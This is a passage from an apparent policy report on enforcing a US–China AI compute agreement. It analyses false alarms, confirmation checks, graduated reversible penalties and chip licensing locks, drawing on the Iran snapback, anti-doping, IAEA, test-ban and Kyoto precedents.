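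The American records come from officials and senators who had reasons to reassure the public, and they describe only errors that people caught. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They also recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack is under way from that of responding. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be to keep the secretariat's analysts out of decisions about penalties.

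### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The recent case closest to an automatic treaty penalty is the return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. A 2015 agreement had restricted Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 let any state taking part in the agreement start a process to restore them, known as "snapback". Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that a state with a complaint was to take it first to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it, and could then notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would return automatically unless the council adopted a resolution to continue the relief within 30 days of the notification.

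Because the vote was on continuing the relief, any permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto the resolution, so one such member could both start the process and make sure that it finished. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the council on 28 August, and the deadline was midnight GMT on 28 September (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'*). A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief for six months failed, and the sanctions returned.

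The complaint had to concern "significant non-performance", but the resolution set no measurable threshold for this, and no neutral body had to decide whether the evidence showed it. The E3 (2025), as the three European governments call themselves, wrote to the council that they "believe" Iran to be in significant non-performance. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that the council had determined this, but the mechanism did not require the council to determine anything.

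The complaint still had strong factual support. The Europeans cited more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, some of it at 60% purity against a limit of 3.67%. Iran mostly disputed their right to complain, arguing that they had lost their status as participants by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification unlawful and contrary to the deal's dispute procedure. Russia also argued that the Europeans had not completed that procedure. In 2020, most of the council had rejected a US attempt to use the mechanism on similar grounds, because the United States had left the deal.

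The history behind the complaint also resembles the sequence in the table, though it began with a political choice rather than a false finding. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran then gradually exceeded those limits. After Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the Europeans listed the loss of monitoring among their grounds for restoring sanctions. The suspension came before the clock started, so the restored sanctions did not cause it.

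The Europeans tried to use the threat of sanctions to restore access. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. After the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said the Cairo agreement no longer applied, and Iran formally ended it in November after the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution. Whether access would have improved without the sanctions is unknown.

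The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, and Russia was to take over the council's presidency that month, so the Europeans had to act by the end of August or risk losing the option. An expiry date can push governments to use a trigger while they still have it. In the reference case, a trigger modelled on Resolution 2231 would let the United States or China suspend the other's market access on its own assertion, without having to forge anything.

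### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some proposals would use force without a treaty or a joint verifier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying through covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and wider hostilities.

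*Superintelligence Strategy* recognises that an attack on the wrong target could start a conflict. It recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. But a project becomes a target when any rival *believes* that it poses an unacceptable risk, and, as with the sanctions on Iran, the rule sets no standard of evidence for that belief.

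Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that a mistaken response could escalate. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and begin sabotage, which could lead to retaliation. Counting chips and data centres can also miss progress, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built at relatively low cost. If a breakthrough might take only days, a frightened government can't wait for better evidence, and each side may want to strike first because it expects the other to do so. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them.

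Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to such AI dangerous, with or without their proposal. They expect the critical stage, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They argue that red lines can start out vague because governments can clarify them in talks, and because a rival can learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it has crossed one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also compares deterrence with a race and concludes that both raise the risk of escalation.

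This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of mistaken attacks. Covert sabotage is especially difficult, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack, but they also point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide one. If the target thinks its run failed by chance, it doesn't learn that it crossed a line. The reverse error is just as plausible. Chips in large clusters often fail, and a laboratory that has an unusual number of failures in one week might conclude that a rival attacked it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, covert action keeps errors private, which is the condition that traps peaceful players in conflict.

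Inspections and shared data would help, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but they are most of what a treaty would provide. The calculation of how much evidence a response needs suggests that destroying a data centre should require near certainty, which a government relying on spies would rarely have without inspections or shared data.

### Why an automatic rule might calm a dispute

Political decisions can also turn errors into attacks, as they did at Al-Shifa. One good reason to think that automatic penalties might cause fewer crises is that a penalty required by a rule reveals little about the government that applies it. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that the American government is hostile. If penalties are optional, and a hostile government would punish ambiguous evidence 90% of the time and a friendly one 30% of the time, a penalty should raise China's estimate to 25%. If a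 treaty requires the penalty, both kinds of government would impose it, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

An automatic penalty can avoid seeming hostile only if the rule leaves no important choice to the accuser. Iran had known about snapback for ten years but still treated the sanctions as hostile, partly because three governments had chosen to start the process. An automatic penalty based on an instrument's reading would be harder to blame on a rival, unless the accused state suspected planted evidence or thought the rival had written the test in its own favour.

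The other reason is that a reliable penalty may prevent the violation that would have caused a worse crisis. Suppose that without an automatic trigger a state cheats in 10% of years and half of those cases lead to a crisis, so cheating causes a crisis in 5% of years. With a trigger, the state cheats in 2% of years, which reduces crises from cheating to 1% of years. If each false alarm has a 20% chance of escalating, a yearly false-alarm rate of 1% adds only 0.2 percentage points, so the trigger prevents far more crises than it causes. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, it causes as many as it prevents. The naive weekly test from the earlier example exceeds that rate even at a single site.

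Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe when such a "tripwire" can work in a long relationship where one side can keep making larger claims on the other. Lawful behaviour must rarely cross the threshold, while a slightly more aggressive claim must cross it much more often. Both sides must also care enough about the future, and both must be able to see the signal. If only the defender sees it, the defender is tempted to ignore a bad reading that it attributes to chance, and the other side can't tell that it has done so. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in this case, for a large class of strategies, the defender can't secure any gain from the relationship. An automatic trigger that acted on secret evidence could still impose penalties, but the accused state couldn't tell whether it had crossed the line or the verifier had made a mistake.

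## Confirmation before the response takes effect

A treaty can reduce the risk of a mistaken penalty by requiring a second check, or confirmation stage, between the first alarm and the response. The response remains automatic but follows only if both checks point to a violation. The second check takes time and often needs access to the accused state's sites.

### What a second test adds

In the earlier example of 200 sites with two violators, one round of tests produces an average of 1.9 true alarms and 1.98 false ones, so an alarm is 49% likely to be true. Suppose the verifier tests every flagged site again, with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the second test confirms an average of about 1.8 true alarms and 0.02 false ones. A confirmed alarm is then about 99% likely to be true.

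If half of the original false alarms have a cause that also misleads the second test, such as a lawful workload with a rhythm like that of training, the second test confirms about one false alarm instead of 0.02. A confirmed alarm is then only about 65% likely to be true. More tests with the same weakness would not help. A third would lower the figure to 63%, because it would miss one in 20 of the remaining true alarms and remove almost none of the remaining false ones.

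The table shows how the result depends on this overlap.

| Share of false alarms that the second test repeats | Confirmed alarms that are true, 2 violators in 200 | Confirmed alarms that are true, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 65% | 15% |
| 100% | 48% | 8% |

In the earlier example, a trade suspension required a 33% probability of a violation and the harshest response required 91%. If one site in 1,000 is in violation, positive results from two independent tests justify the suspension but fall just short of justifying the harshest response. If the tests share half of their false alarms, two positive results do not justify even the suspension.

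Confirmation could also make frequent testing practical. Weekly tests at 198 compliant sites produced about 103 false alarms a year. A second test whose errors were independent of the first's would cut that to about one, but a second test that repeated half of the false alarms would leave more than 50.

A violator is now caught only if both tests are positive, so the detection rate falls from 95% to about 90%. This matters little if the violation lasts for weeks, because the verifier gets another chance every week. The verifier can also recover most of the loss by running a third test whenever the second one clears a flagged site, and letting the third decide. If the errors are independent, the detection rate returns to nearly 95% and a confirmed alarm is still 98% likely to be true.

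Two tests are independent only if they fail for different reasons. Kimpson and colleagues tried three classifiers on unusual lawful loads, and all three made the same mistakes, so a verifier that used one to confirm another would have repeated nearly every error. The next table compares three ways to check an alarm from a power meter.

| Cause of the false alarm | Analyse the same readings again | Take new readings from the same meter | Inspect the site and its records |
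|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the analysis | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Passing fluctuation | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Faulty meter | Missed | Missed | Usually caught |
| Lawful work that resembles training | Missed | Missed if the work continues | Usually caught |
| Workload that an intruder planted | Missed | Missed if the work continues | Sometimes caught |

### A and B samples in sport

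Anti-doping officials use a two-test rule that works like the middle columns of the table. They divide an athlete's urine sample between two sealed bottles, A and B. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which applies from January 2027, a violation is sufficiently proven if the B analysis finds the same substance or the athlete waives that analysis.

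The A and B bottles contain the same urine, so the B analysis can reveal a laboratory mix-up or a contaminated instrument, but not how the substance got into the athlete's body. In March 2024 the tennis player Jannik Sinner tested positive for traces of a banned steroid, and a new sample eight days later was also positive. A tribunal accepted that the steroid came from his physiotherapist, who had treated a cut with a spray and then massaged him. Both samples had the same innocent cause, so the second was no further evidence that he had cheated.

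WADA holds athletes responsible for whatever is in their samples, even if it got there through accidental contamination, and considers their degree of fault only when setting the penalty. Sinner eventually accepted a three-month ban because athletes answer for their staff's mistakes. A treaty could likewise hold a cloud provider responsible if a customer secretly used its chips for a prohibited run, with a penalty that depended on how much care the provider had taken.

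Proving innocence can still be hard. Sport Integrity Australia's *Summary of Major Changes*, on an early draft of the 2027 code, lists questions that contamination cases had raised, including whether athletes can prove they did not take a substance intentionally if they can't establish its source. The Chinese cloud provider that lost two weeks of records would have the same problem.

The choice of laboratory also affects whether the accused will trust the second result. Under the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 6*, New Zealand's anti-doping body alone chooses the laboratory. Athletes may attend the B analysis or send a representative, according to *Adverse Analytical Finding (AAF)*, a guide from SEARADO, Southeast Asia's regional anti-doping organisation. A great power would probably want at least that right, and a say in choosing the laboratory.

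### Unaccounted-for nuclear material

The IAEA faces a version of this problem whenever it checks whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator takes the amount of material at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the amount measured at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for.

For a plant that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical inventory should be zero, and the IAEA advises investigating any other result as a possible accounting mistake. Plants that handle powders or liquids almost always have some difference because no measurement is exact, so the IAEA tests whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain. The agency usually sets the false-alarm probability for these tests at 5% or less.

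Even so, the test can be weak at a large plant. When a plant separates plutonium from used fuel, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% of the material. If the plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, and a 5% false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at about 132 kilograms. The agency plans its inspections around losses of 8 kilograms of plutonium because it can't rule out that this is enough for a bomb. Losing that much would raise the yearly chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. More frequent balances help because each covers less material, and inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

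An alarm leads to an investigation, in which inspectors compare records and the operator may measure the material again. In 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 70 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, probably because powder had stuck inside its sealed work boxes. The operator closed the plant, cleaned out the equipment and measured what it recovered. By late 1996 the unexplained amount was below 10 kilograms. An automatic penalty triggered at 8 kilograms, or even at 50, would have punished a state that had apparently diverted nothing.

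But the investigation took more than two years, and the IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks. If Japan had taken the plutonium, confirmation would have come far too late. The AI equivalent would be a check that took longer than the suspected training run.

The agency's accounting rules also allow corrections to fix a mistake or record a better measurement. Each correction must identify the entry it changes, so inspectors can see both figures. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to records of chip use, so that an operator could correct an honest logging error without appearing to hide something.

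### Deadlines in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets a deadline for almost every step between a suspicious signal and an inspection. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state can ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the other must answer within 48 hours. A state can also request an inspection immediately. The head of the treaty organisation then asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must vote within 96 hours of the inspection request, so its members should have the explanation before they decide.

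If the request gets the required 30 votes, inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request. They begin with the least intrusive methods and may drill only if a majority of the council agrees. They report their progress within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority votes within 72 hours to stop it. It can last 60 days, and the council can add up to 70 more.

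The accused state may keep inspectors away from some places to protect its secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. It also has 48 hours to comment on the draft report. The inspection is the confirmation stage, but no response follows automatically. The council considers whether a violation has occurred, and the conference of all members decides on any penalty.

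Requiring a vote before an inspection would work badly in an agreement between two powers, because the accused could vote against it. An AI agreement between the United States and China could avoid this by making the inspection automatic, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, and leaving any political decision until the inspectors have reported. An innocent state might then have to accept some unnecessary visits, but no government could block an inspection that might clear or expose it.

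### Data corrections under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrial countries from 2008, came closer to an automatic penalty. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. Because emissions figures are estimates based on fuel use and other data, the rules required a review of the data before any penalty.

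Each year a team of experts from other countries examined the figures. If it found a problem, the country had six weeks to comment or send better estimates. If the team was still dissatisfied, it could substitute its own estimate, which it deliberately set high, so the country had a good reason to fix the data itself. After the last review of a period, countries had another 100 days to buy emission permits to cover any excess. The protocol's enforcement body could begin a case for exceeding the limit only after those 100 days. It had to allow ten weeks for a reply and another ten after its preliminary finding.

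The rules also tolerated small errors. A country could lose its right to trade permits if corrections exceeded 7% of its reported emissions in one year, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20. In April 2008 the enforcement body suspended Greece from permit trading because its system for estimating emissions did not meet the rules. Greece improved the system and regained its rights that November.

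The first period ended in 2012, but the final 100 days did not end until November 2015. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, left the protocol in December 2012 and never faced the penalty. A delay of years is tolerable for emissions, which do their harm gradually, but the same schedule would be useless against a training run.

A treaty can at least prevent an accused state from withdrawing before an inspection is complete. The test-ban treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and an inspection must end within about four and a half months of the request.

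### Three inspections or seven

The parties have to agree on access before they can confirm an alarm. In the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the alarm would have been a seismic signal that might be an earthquake, and inspectors would have visited the site to check. Washington originally wanted 12 to 20 visits a year. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had said two to four might be enough, but Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that no inspections were necessary and that he was offering two or three only for the sake of agreement.

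By April 1963 the Western request was down to seven. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963) contains a letter in which President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called the remaining difference "real and substantial" but not impossible to resolve.

A simple calculation supports both parts of that judgment, that seven visits would have been clearly better than three and that neither number would have made detection certain. Suppose that seismologists could not identify 50 events a year, a figure chosen for illustration, and that inspectors picked which events to visit at random. Seven visits would have a 14% chance of including the site of a single secret test, compared with 6% for three. If the Soviet Union tested five times, the chance of visiting at least one of the sites would be 55% with seven visits and 28% with three.

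Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the procedures first. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy offered security precautions during their journeys. Khrushchev also suggested allowing inspections only in earthquake zones, but Kennedy objected that an unexplained event in a place without earthquakes would be especially suspicious.

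One proposed compromise was a quota covering several years, which would let a government save its inspections for the most suspicious events. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, gives the rumoured Western offer as 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The compromise failed, and on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his own offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections.

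A compromise on the number of inspections might not have produced a complete ban. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement even within the Kennedy administration about how many it needed. The American negotiator also suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China, and a limited ban served that purpose just as well.

An AI agreement could also fail because of disputes over inspectors' access. Daley argues that better AI tools would let inspectors detect more violations but also learn more secrets from the same visit, so better monitoring could make access harder to negotiate. SIPRI's *Verification* concluded during the Cold War that on-site inspection was considerably less useful than many people in the West believed, for both political and technical reasons.

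A yearly quota would also work badly with a test that often raises false alarms. The weekly test in the earlier example raises about two a week, so a quota of seven inspections would run out in less than four weeks if each alarm led to an inspection. The secretariat would need a cheaper check before any visit, such as re-running a sample of the site's declared work, and could save inspections for alarms that check did not explain.

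### How much a delay costs

Gan's model of an AI pause gives a rough estimate of how much time is available for confirmation. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop advancing. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader must find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. A secret programme begun at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a programme begun later would catch up faster, taking 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two.

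The less time the leader has to respond, the more tempted the follower is to cheat, and the more the two countries have to spend on monitoring to deter cheating. With the model's illustrative payoffs, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the leader has less than about 6.9 months to respond. Catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, and the pause can't be sustained after that.

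If the leader needs an extra month to respond after a finding, the pause can be sustained only while catch-up time is at least 7.9 months, which is until month 14.8. With two extra months, the minimum is 8.9 months and the pause lasts until month 10.9. Catch-up time shrinks by about a quarter of a month each month, so each extra month of delay shortens the pause by about four months.

A confirmation stage would add to the response time in the same way. By interpolation between Gan's figures, a ten-day check would shorten the sustainable pause by about a month and a half. An inspection of the maximum length allowed by the test-ban treaty would leave a pause of only about two months. Lost detections would shorten the pause less. If the second check took no time but wrongly cleared 5% of the violations found by the first, the pause would last until about month 17.

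If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can be sustained to month 30.6 even when a confirmation check delays the response by one month.

These figures include the delay that confirmation causes but not its benefit, because Gan assumes that every finding is true. If some findings were false, acting immediately would sometimes end a pause that both countries were observing. Gan notes that false findings could make cooperation harder. The payoffs are also assumptions, so the dates are less informative than the rate at which delay shortens the pause.

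### What the rule has to specify

The treaty has to define which checks count as independent, and it should do so by what could make each one wrong. Two checks by different organisations can share a mistake, as French and American intelligence did with the Niger forgeries. For the reference case, the treaty could require the second check to use a different instrument, different records and different analysts. An alarm from a power meter would then need support from chip logs, a re-run of declared work or an inspection.

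The parties can also measure the overlap during a trial period. With two violators among 200 sites, the harshest response in the example is justified only if the second check repeats less than about 9% of the original false alarms. If the second check repeated none of 33 false alarms, the parties could be 95% confident that its repeat rate was below that threshold. At two false alarms a week, collecting 33 would take about four months. The parties would need longer if most of the false alarms came from the same few sites.

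It must also name everyone who has to cooperate. An accused government can promise access to a data centre, but the cloud provider holds the records, its customers know what they ran, and the chip's designer may be the only one able to explain a strange log. Some of these parties may be in other countries. National laws would have to require them to answer the secretariat. If the alarm came from a government's secret intelligence, that government should also have to give inspectors enough information to know what to check.

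The treaty needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes without a result. If the alarm lapses, a guilty state can escape the response by stalling, but if the response takes effect, an innocent state can be punished because the secretariat was slow. The treaty could let the alarm lapse if the secretariat is late but not if the accused state withheld records. The parties would also have to decide whether milder measures apply during the check.

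A compliance lock needs its own version of this rule. If the chip stops working as soon as its own test fails, there is no time for a second check. Designers could build in a waiting period or require several parties to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest the approval requirement for verification tools that can also enforce rules. But it would create another veto unless the accused state had no vote.

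The hardest provision concerns refusal. In sport, refusing a test without a compelling reason is a violation, and so is missing a test or failing to report one's whereabouts three times in 12 months. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could likewise define refusal to cooperate as a separate procedural violation, or presume that a state that refuses has broken the main rule.

The choice matters because compliant states sometimes refuse inspections too. Suppose 90% of violators and 20% of compliant states would refuse. A refusal after one alarm would then raise the probability of a violation from 49% to about 81%. That would justify the trade suspension but not the harshest response. If fear of losing military or commercial secrets made compliant states refuse as often as violators, a refusal would not raise the probability.

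North Korea's case was a real-world test of such a rule. In 1992 the IAEA's samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 the IAEA's board gave it a month to admit inspectors to two sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance. The refusal did not block the finding, because the board did not have to establish how much plutonium North Korea had hidden. But the inspectors still did not get in, and in May the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal.

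In the reference case, treating refusal as a separate violation seems safer than presuming guilt, provided that the accused state can first offer another way to answer the question. It might propose inspectors from a neutral country, or let the secretariat examine encrypted records on a machine that both sides have checked. If the state rejected every workable method, it would face the penalty for refusal, and the secretariat would not have to claim that it had found a secret training run.

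## Graduated and reversible responses

In a graduated response, the treaty sets out steps of rising severity, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. The verifier can take mild steps while it is still trying to confirm an alarm, and most false alarms should end there. If a step is also reversible, the parties can repair some of the harm from a mistake that gets past the early checks.

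### Five steps for unclear evidence

Baker and colleagues list five options, in roughly rising order, for a verifier whose evidence does not settle whether a state has complied.

The mildest response is to ask for an explanation, as the US-Soviet commissions often did. Answering takes an innocent operator a few hours of staff time, so any alarm justifies asking.

The verifier can also inspect one company, building or group of employees more closely, for example by checking a larger sample of its chips. Similarly, the IAEA can have a plant remeasure its entire stock of nuclear material. This takes time and money, but Baker and colleagues argue that the expense gives operators a reason to keep careful records.

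More intrusive checks reveal information the agreement normally keeps secret. A compliance test would ordinarily show the verifier only whether the work passed. The parties could let it output a few kilobytes of data instead, which is far too little to copy a large model but might reveal an algorithm. People could also read the declared code, starting with the operator's employees and moving, if necessary, to the verifier's staff.

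In extreme cases the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator turns off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues assume that renting one advanced chip costs $2 an hour. At that rate, stopping ten thousand chips costs about $480,000 a day, not counting customers' losses. A pause also covers only declared clusters, so a state with a secret data centre could keep it running.

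The last option is to apply part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest this to deter a state from accumulating many ambiguous violations into a significant one. Such a response still needs evidence. Under the earlier rule, a response is justified when the probability of a violation exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a tenth of a trade suspension does a tenth of the harm that a full one does, and prevents a tenth as much, the required probability stays the same. A partial penalty needs less evidence only if it deters more than in proportion to its size. Applying the whole penalty at random seems worse still, because an innocent state that was selected would bear all of it.

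The next table applies the rule with illustrative harms, setting *M* at 100 throughout. A step that prevents less harm would need a higher probability.

| Step | Harm to an innocent party | Probability of a violation needed | Can the parties undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | 0.1 | 0.1% | There is little to undo |
| Focused investigation | 1 | 1% | Mostly, apart from the time lost |
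| Pause at one site | 10 | 9% | The chips can restart, but the lost time is gone |
| More intrusive checks | 20 | 17% | No, because inspectors can't forget what they saw |
| Full trade suspension | 50 | 33% | Trade can resume, but some customers may not return |

The table puts a pause at one site before the intrusive checks because a short pause there may do less lasting harm than letting a rival's staff read the code. Baker and colleagues list a pause after those checks, but they have in mind one that might stop all of a state's clusters.

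### A scheme for the reference case

An agreement like Daley's could use the following steps. The secretariat runs the first four under fixed rules, and only the last requires a political decision.

| Step | Condition | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any alarm | The provider and its government explain, and the secretariat checks the explanation against the records | 2 days |
| 2 | The records do not support the explanation | Inspectors visit the site and re-run a sample of its work | 8 days |
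| 3 | The inspectors' results support the alarm | The unexplained chips stop while inspectors examine code and stored models | 10 days |
| 4 | A different team, using different evidence, confirms the violation | The other party suspends some market access, and the pause continues | 90 days, renewable |
| 5 | Leaders on both sides have seen the evidence | Heavier measures, by political decision | Set by the leaders |

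Suppose one site in 1,000 is in violation and the weekly test has its usual error rates. Each later check wrongly clears 10% of violators. The records check passes 30% of false alarms on to the next step, the inspection passes on 10%, and the final check passes on 5%. These three rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently.

In the false alarm from the first section, a software fault destroys two weeks of records for a busy chatbot run by a Chinese provider. The alarm raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 8.7%. The provider blames the fault, but the secretariat has no records to check, so the case moves to the second step with the probability at 22%. The inspectors find copies of many of the missing records on a backup server and reproduce a sample of the chatbot's answers. The case closes by day 10, and the provider has lost staff time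 but no computing time. The probability is still about 3%, because a violator might also have passed the inspection. The secretariat should therefore check the site more often for a while.

In the true case, the provider is 14 days into a secret 60-day training run when the alarm is raised. It also blames a software fault. The inspectors find that the chatbot had too few users to keep ten thousand chips busy, and the probability of a violation rises to 72%. The chips stop ten days after the alarm, with 36 days of training left. Inspectors then find a partly trained model in storage, and a second team confirms its origin from network logs. The probability reaches 98%, and the trade suspension begins on day 20.

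The scheme could have suspended trade when the probability of a violation reached 72%, since the threshold is only 33%. But ten more days of checking do little harm once the chips have stopped, and the 72% depends on a guess about the base rate. If only one site in 10,000 were in violation, the probability would be 20% after the inspection, too low for a suspension, and 82% after the final check.

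Over a year, the 198 compliant sites in the earlier example would raise about 103 false alarms. Roughly 31 would lead to a visit and three to a pause. A mistaken suspension would happen about once every six or seven years. But if half of the false alarms that misled the inspectors also misled the second team, mistaken suspensions would happen more than once a year. The three checks together would also clear 27% of violators that had raised an alarm, although a long training run would give the weekly test further chances to catch them.

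### Limiting the harm from mistakes

If a measure has an expiry date, the verifier has to justify it again to extend it. The UN sanctions that returned in 2025 have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In the scheme above, a suspension ends after 90 days unless the secretariat shows that its evidence still holds and answers whatever the accused state has submitted. A guilty state couldn't just wait for the deadline, because it would still have to explain the model in storage.

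New evidence should end a response as automatically as a finding starts it. Suppose the secretariat learns after the final check that the power meter behind the first alarm was faulty. Without that alarm, the probability would be 32.7%, just under the 33.3% that a suspension requires, so trade would resume even though the state still looked suspicious.

If an appeal stops a penalty, guilty states will appeal, and some may obstruct the appeals panel, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body. If the penalty continues, an innocent state keeps losing trade while it waits. One compromise would be to leave pauses and suspensions in force, delay heavier penalties, and give the panel 30 days to rule. A neutral institution should fill any vacancies on the panel.

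A fund to which all parties contribute could pay compensation. Three mistaken ten-day pauses a year, each at a site with ten thousand chips, would cost about $15 million in lost rent. The payments would only shift the harm to other parties, but they would give an innocent government less reason to retaliate. They would also make all parties pay for mistakes caused by poor instruments. The fund should pay less to an operator whose carelessness prolonged the case, or operators would have less reason to keep good backups.

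A cap on penalties limits the harm one mistake can do. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, explain that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its organisation suspend a state's rights, possibly including its vote, but not its membership. In the month-long spiral traced earlier, a limit of one automatic penalty per dispute until leaders had met would have prevented the lock from shutting down Chinese data centres. But a state with much to gain may break the rules and accept a capped penalty, so the scheme leaves heavier measures to a political decision.

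### Permissions that keep chips running

Compliance locks are the hardest case because a chip can stop without any of these steps. Under the offline licensing described in the first section, a chip stops or slows when it runs out of permitted computing. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), each new allowance is a digital licence signed by a regulator, and the chip checks the signature before accepting it. In a version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier signs a renewal only after checking the chip's own signed records of its work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests renewals could be automatic under normal conditions and refused in high-risk cases.

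The danger is that the chips stop if their licences are not renewed. A crashed licensing server, a lost key or a hostile official would have the same effect as a finding of violation, and the operator might not know which was the cause. If many licences expired on the same day, lawful services would stop together.

The firmware design recommends storing several licences on each chip, which gives the operator time to object but gives a cheat the same time to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Ten thousand A100 chips, at their published 32-bit peak, would need 59 days to reach that limit, so each could hold enough licences to cover the 20 days of the scheme above. In the 8-bit format, the same chips would reach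 the limit in less than two days. A hundred thousand of them would reach it in six days even in the 32-bit format. Stored licences can therefore protect small sites but may not protect the largest.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also mentions a lock that only slows the chips. With such a lock, a mistaken refusal would do less damage, because the slower chips might still serve some users.

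The last section mentioned requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. The number of approvals required greatly affects the error rate. Suppose five parties handle renewals, and each wrongly refuses 2% of the time, independently of the others. If a renewal needs all five signatures, about 10% of lawful renewals fail. If any three are enough, about one in 13,000 fails. Allies might refuse together, though, which would weaken this protection. Neither rule works well with only two parties, because requiring both signatures gives each state a veto over the other's industry, while accepting either lets a state license itself. The United States and China would need a neutral third signatory, which would then decide every dispute between them.

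Baker and colleagues also describe a design in which the verifier can see licence requests but can't block them. A small set of the accused state's own chips approves all requests, and the verifier monitors every communication with those chips. If a hidden cluster requested licences, the verifier would notice computing that didn't come from any declared site. The lock would then raise an alarm, and the ordinary steps would follow.

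This removes the verifier's power to shut down lawful computing by mistake. Someone could still sabotage the approving chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places. The design also loses the lock's main advantage, the ability to stop a violation without anyone's cooperation. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a first agreement between rivals, because neither is likely to install a switch that the other controls.

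### The EU's excessive deficit procedure

The European Union has had a graduated and partly automatic penalty scheme since 2011. Its members are supposed to keep their yearly budget deficits at or below 3% of GDP. If a country exceeds that limit, the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, can open an excessive deficit procedure and set a deadline for correcting the deficit.

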